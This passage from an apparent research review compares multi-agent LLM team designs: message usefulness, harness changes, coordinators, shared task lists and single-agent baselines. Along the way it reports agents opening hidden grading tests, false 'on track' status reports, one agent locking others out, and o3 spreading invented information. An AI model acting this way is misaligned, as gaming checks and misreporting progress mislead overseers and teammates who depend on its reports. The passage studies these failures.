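| Shared detail, such as a format or value | The agents' pieces have to fit together. | The pieces are independent. |
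| Question | It asks for something specific, and somebody answers. | It is a broad request for advice. |
| Plan | It changes what an agent does next. | It only adds ideas to a task that nobody has started. |
| Status report | Another agent is waiting for the result. | Nothing has changed since the last one. |
| Thanks, praise or repetition | Almost never. | It triggers turns for others. |

Whether a message is worth sending also depends on the harness. If the harness shows everyone a list of finished subtasks, announcing a finished subtask adds nothing. Even an important message is useless if it sits unread while the recipient acts, which is why the teams that placed group orders did better when agents had to read their messages before ordering. Reports to a lead are useful when they are the lead's only source of information, but Samway's teams already had another source.

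False messages are worse than empty ones because recipients base decisions on them. If an agent reports that a search is "on track" when it hasn't begun, that can stop another agent from starting it. A group may therefore gain more from checking a few important claims than from sending fewer messages.

Acknowledgements are usually waste, but some contain a commitment. When the Argon agent asked its colleagues to hold their queries, one replied, "I am holding all 8 of my queries per task". A filter that removed every reply beginning with agreement might have deleted this one, leaving the Argon agent unsure whether it could plan the search for both of them.

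## What happens when the model or the team's design is changed

The best way to test the four explanations is to change one part of a group, keep the rest the same and see how the discussion and the work change. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

| Main cause of the talk | Newer model | Better tools | Named owners for the work | Stricter message rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training | Talk changes if the training has changed | Little effect | Agents still send needless replies | Fewer messages, but more plans and documents |
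| Tools that make acting hard | Less talk if the model handles tools better | Less talk, more work | Little effect | Fewer messages, no more work |
| Unclear responsibility | Little effect, unless the model divides work better | Little effect | Less talk, more work | Agents duplicate work or wait |
| The harness | Little effect, unless the model is readier to stay silent | Little effect | Agents without work still talk | Less talk, and more work if the saved turns go to the task |

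Changing the model is a poor way to separate the explanations. A newer model usually has different chat training and more skill with tools, and it may also be better at dividing up work, so several explanations could account for a drop in talk after an upgrade. No experiment with groups has changed the tools alone and counted messages, so most of the evidence comes from changes to the model, the roles and the message rules.

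### Game-building groups of up to 80 agents

In an experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. It varied the model, the size of the group and the prompt. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and each group shared a forum and a store of code. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

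Changing how the prompt organized the agents had little effect. The basic prompt told them to form teams and work together. Another prescribed the kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The model mattered much more than the team's design. With 80 agents, the groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, or about one per agent per hour, but merged few of them. Groups running the newer models merged most of their changes. The share of changes merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for the two older models.

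The older models' groups therefore produced plenty of work, but their changes often conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them. Anthropic did not report how much the agents wrote on the forum, so they may also have talked too much, but the abandoned changes are enough to explain the low merge rate.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by collaborating very little. Anthropic measured how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, giving more weight to the files where the agent had written the most. This share was very low for the median agent running either model. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on each other's files a fair amount and merged most of their changes. A high merge rate can therefore mean either that agents coordinate well or that they have little to coordinate.

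These results suggest that giving agents titles is not enough to settle who should act. But uncertainty about who should do what was a real problem. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop".

Newer models were also better at using messages to settle a conflict. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. Groups running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most groups running Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 either never settled or ended with one agent locking the others out. Agents reached many of the truces by writing apologies and explanations, which a strict limit on messages might have prevented.

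### A coordinator in name only

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for all 1,902 runs of their main experiment. In one task, the researchers divided the four parts of a small program's specification among the agents. In the other, each agent was responsible for consecutive steps in a chain of calculations. The main teams had up to eight agents.

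Naming one agent the coordinator in its prompt did not reliably improve a team's success, and the other agents did not send it noticeably more messages than they sent each other. The best comparison comes from a repeat of the first task with eight agents, two of which held contradictory rules. Teams without a coordinator succeeded in 69 of 91 runs (76%) and teams with one in 69 of 93 (74%). The repeat was necessary because agents in the main experiment had opened the hidden grading tests in 234 runs.

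The same repeat tested a rule that teams must pass all shared information through files. Teams sent an average of 134 messages per run when they could coordinate as they liked, and 26 under the rule. The success rate was about the same (79% against 80%), so most of those messages were unnecessary once the information was in a file.

In the main experiment, the rule led eight-agent teams to write about 42% fewer tokens on the divided specification. Much of the talk moved from messages into files. This matches the table's prediction for chat training, but a simpler explanation is that the agents still needed each other's parts of the specification. In the chain of calculations, where agents already passed their results through files, the rule led them to write about 10% more tokens.

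Agents with no work of their own talked the most. The specification had only four parts for eight agents, so four agents had nothing to contribute at the start. They sent 62% of the messages, partly because they had to ask the others for everything. This fits the prediction that clear ownership won't stop agents without work from talking. A smaller team would have avoided many of those messages.

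In a longer chain, which produced invoices in eight steps, teams of two or four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight failed all ten, even though every step had an owner. The agent calculating tax was told to pass on an unrounded figure, and the agent formatting the invoice was told to round only at the end. In smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and could reconcile the two instructions. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run and never agreed on it. Naming an owner for each step therefore helps only if someone is also responsible for making the steps fit together.

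### Listening without stopping work

Message rules can also control when agents receive messages. *AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents on 124 difficult questions about how large programs behave. In one version, an agent had to stop working to wait for messages. In the other, a background program waited for them and displayed each one between the agent's tool calls. The agents were also told to share discoveries as they made them.

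Switching to the background program raised the share of questions answered correctly from 51.6% to 62.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 39.5% to 50.8% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cost per question rose by about a quarter. This is some of the clearest evidence that the harness matters, because the model and the division of labour stayed the same. But this change made it easier for the agents to talk, whereas developers who accept the harness explanation usually restrict talk.

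One question required a record of every request that a storage program received. In the version where listening interrupted work, one agent found the setting that would produce the record but never told the others. In the other version, an agent turned on the record for the whole team and posted the results. The team's answer met all 16 grading criteria, up from 11.

The extra messages in Samway and colleagues' coding teams did not raise scores, but they mostly repeated what the lead would soon receive anyway. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, gave agents a way to pass on findings that would otherwise have arrived too late. Several of these researchers work for the company Coral AI Labs, and most of their results come from a single run per version. On 30 of the questions, they ran each version three times with Opus 4.6, and the background version won every time.

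### A shared list of subtasks

LATTE, a system from May 2026, changes several things at once. The team maintains a shared list of subtasks that records who owns each one and which others must be finished first (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*). For the quiz night, "print the poster" would have to wait for "book the room", but "write the questions" could start immediately.

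The lead begins with a short list of subtasks, and workers add more as they discover them. The lead can assign a subtask, or a free worker can claim one that is ready. If two workers claim the same subtask, the harness accepts the claim it processes first. If a worker does nothing for four rounds, the harness alerts the lead, which can give that worker's subtask to another agent. Workers get turns only when there is work for them.

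The researchers tested teams of five on analysing data, fixing bugs in a program and extending a text-processing library. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with ten runs for each combination of team, model and task. The table compares LATTE with two teams that had no shared list, one made up of an ordinary lead and four workers and the other of five peers.

| Average | LATTE | Lead and workers | Peers |
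|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Tokens | 148,000 | 379,000 | 419,000 |
| Minutes | 3.5 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Messages | 20.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Times an agent overwrote another's work | 4.3 | 22.8 | 35.4 |
| Share of rounds in which agents were active | 49% | 80% | 100% |

LATTE's advantages over the peers in accuracy and time could be due to chance, but it clearly used fewer tokens and sent fewer messages. On the faulty program, both teams passed every test, but the peers used 792,000 tokens and LATTE used 227,000.

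Inactivity in this table is not the same as an idle round, because an inactive LATTE agent gets no turn and uses no tokens.

LATTE teams used 65% fewer tokens than the peers, but sending fewer messages accounts for only part of that reduction. Their messages were longer on average, at about 2,100 characters against 1,700, so the total length of their messages was only 30% lower. Much of the reduction in tokens probably came from giving agents fewer turns and having less work to redo. LATTE teams discarded about 5,000 characters of output per run, compared with 78,000 for the peers.

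The researchers also tested a team that couldn't change its list of subtasks after the start. The team's accuracy was 58%, and it used 297,000 tokens. The fixed list had an average of 8.3 subtasks, while LATTE's began with 3.8 and grew as the agents discovered what else was needed. This suggests that a plan can usefully grow if agents are acting on it, unlike the Global Data Mosaic, which the agents expanded before trying any of it.

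But a list that could grow was only one of the differences. The team with the fixed list also couldn't claim subtasks, reassign stalled ones or add checks, and all its workers got a turn every round. The ordinary lead and the peers had no list. LATTE's results therefore fit both explanations, unclear responsibility and needless turns given by the harness, but can't show how much each contributed. Mieczkowski and colleagues' comparison of preassigned and self-assigned work isolates responsibility better, though it also changed how the work was divided.

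Reassignment seems to have helped on its own. The lead took back a stalled subtask in 36% of LATTE runs, and doing the same might have helped the earlier Claude team that spent 13 rounds waiting for one subtask. But keeping the list up to date takes effort, and the researchers say this may not be worthwhile on short tasks that one agent could do, though they did not test an agent working alone.

### A new harness for the same models

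Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, compared two versions of its harness for large groups of agents. The agents had to recreate the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, according to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Planner agents divided the work and worker agents wrote the code. Both versions ran with the same four combinations of models and the same time limit.

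After four hours, the groups using the new harness passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden set of tests, while those using the old one passed between 11% and 77%. The choice of models made much less difference with the new harness. In the game-building groups, a new model helped and a new prompt didn't. Cursor changed much more than a prompt, and its results suggest that a larger change to the team's design can help too.

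The old harness's worst run used Grok 4.5 for every agent. In under two hours, the group made 68,000 changes to the code, about 70 times the pace of the same model in the new harness. It also ran into more than 70,000 conflicts, compared with fewer than 1,000 over the full four hours in the new harness. Some planners had unknowingly assigned the same component twice, and the program ended up with three separate packages for handling SQL, the database query language. Measuring the group's share of talk would have made it look efficient, because it was so active.

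Some of Cursor's remedies involved more writing. Agents had to record design decisions in shared documents, and planners had to make sure that the same question wasn't decided in two parts of the job. The company also built a new system for storing code, added reviewers and had a neutral agent resolve conflicts. Lin can't say how much each change helped, since they were introduced together. The new harness didn't suit every model. The company had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out because it went into "runaway spirals".

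Together with the earlier results, this supports a narrower version of the prediction about responsibility. Giving agents titles such as "coordinator" or "chief executive" has done little, but groups have often improved when somebody settled a particular decision, such as which agent owns a subtask or, in the shared-resource experiments, whose request has priority.

### A pipeline that never got past planning

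The most quoted case of planning crowding out action comes from Jeremy McEntire, head of engineering at Wander. He had four designs each build an application's server software out of seven small services, and published the results in *The Organizational Physics of Multi-Agent AI* (2026). Each design used the same model and had a $50 budget. He scored the results on 28 items, which he sometimes calls tasks. The trade magazine GEN reports the scores of the two middle designs.

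| Design | How the agents worked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent did everything | 100% |
| Hierarchy | A coordinator could delegate to workers | 64% |
| Shared workspace | Eight agents coordinated only through the files they left | 32% |
| Pipeline | Specialists worked in sequence, with a review between stages | 0% |

McEntire gives conflicting accounts of the pipeline's spending. He writes in *Your Agentic AI Is Recreating the Meetings It Was Supposed to Replace* that it used its entire $50 on planning. But in Pulse 2.0's *Interview With Jeremy McEntire About The Organizational Physics Of Multi-Agent AI*, he says it spent $1.90 on five planning stages, never wrote any implementation code and did not exhaust its budget. The interview account is probably right, because it is more specific and he explicitly rejects the larger figure there. If so, the pipeline still had $48.10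 left to build the software. A tighter budget wouldn't have helped, because the pipeline had to settle its plan before it could start coding and never settled it.

The other two designs offer less support for the idea that talk was the problem. The hierarchy's coordinator refused to delegate because handing over work risked producing parts that didn't fit together. The hierarchy therefore worked much like the single agent, but it scored 36 percentage points lower. McEntire gives only one score per design, so the difference may be due to chance, or it may come from the hierarchy's instructions. The eight agents in the shared workspace did not message each other, and their services were incompatible at every boundary, so they may have needed more discussion.

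McEntire also reports that reviewers rejected 87% of submissions. In the Pulse 2.0 interview, he describes four code rejections that contained 69 subjective objections and no verifiable error. These rejections presumably come from his two other studies of pipelines, since a pipeline that wrote no code can't have had code rejected.

A practitioner designed this small study to test his own theory and published it through his own press. According to the theory, information gets lost each time one agent hands work to another, and the overhead depends on the number of links between agents rather than on the model's ability. He estimates that overhead grows from about 25% of the total with three fully connected agents to nearly 70% with fifteen.

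Destefanis and Aste's results are consistent with this, even though teams of eight and sixteen agents sent almost the same number of messages on a chain of 16 steps, about 47 per run. The larger teams sent more of their messages to everyone. If every agent read what it received, doubling the team raised the number of messages read from about 120 to 520.

In the game-building groups, newer models merged far more of their work, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that a better model doesn't reduce the overhead. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by avoiding shared work, though, which reduces the number of links between agents but not the effort each one takes.

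### One agent or a group

McEntire's single agent earned a perfect score, so no team could have beaten it. Harder tasks with matched budgets give a fairer comparison.

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, a single Opus 4.6 agent answered 32.3% of the questions at $2.96 each, while the team answered 62.1% at $19.45 each. To match the budgets, the researchers ran the single agent through all the questions six times and kept its best complete run, which reached 37.9%. Combining the best answers from all six runs might have raised that score, but the team's lead is large. A single agent running the newer Opus 4.8 reached 57.2%, so on this task the team design improved the score slightly more than the model upgrade did.

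*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 for both the team and the single agent. In one task, they had to make a computation run faster on an AMD chip. After each had spent $300, the team's version was 2.13 times as fast as the original and the single agent's was 1.65 times as fast. On another optimisation task, the two were close after spending $200 each. The single agent took the full 20 hours to spend that much, while the team spent $509 in the same time and ended with the fastest program. A team can therefore be worth using because it can spend more money before a deadline, even if each dollar achieves no more.

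On simpler tasks, the extra agents may add nothing. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text. After tuning, both succeeded on 73.9% of the tasks, even when the team could use two to three times as much computation.

The best available evidence on open-ended goals still comes from the AI Village's few trials with single agents. These agents typically did about as well as the whole group, though Tekofsky gives no scores or budgets for the trials. If the comparison holds, most of the group's extra computing time produced little, but misclicks and false information will have wasted some of that time, not just talk. Tekofsky suggests that the strongest agents might do better alone, since weaker ones sometimes derailed them.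 The team removed o3 from the Village after it had repeatedly spread invented information for months, so for some groups the most useful change may be removing an agent.
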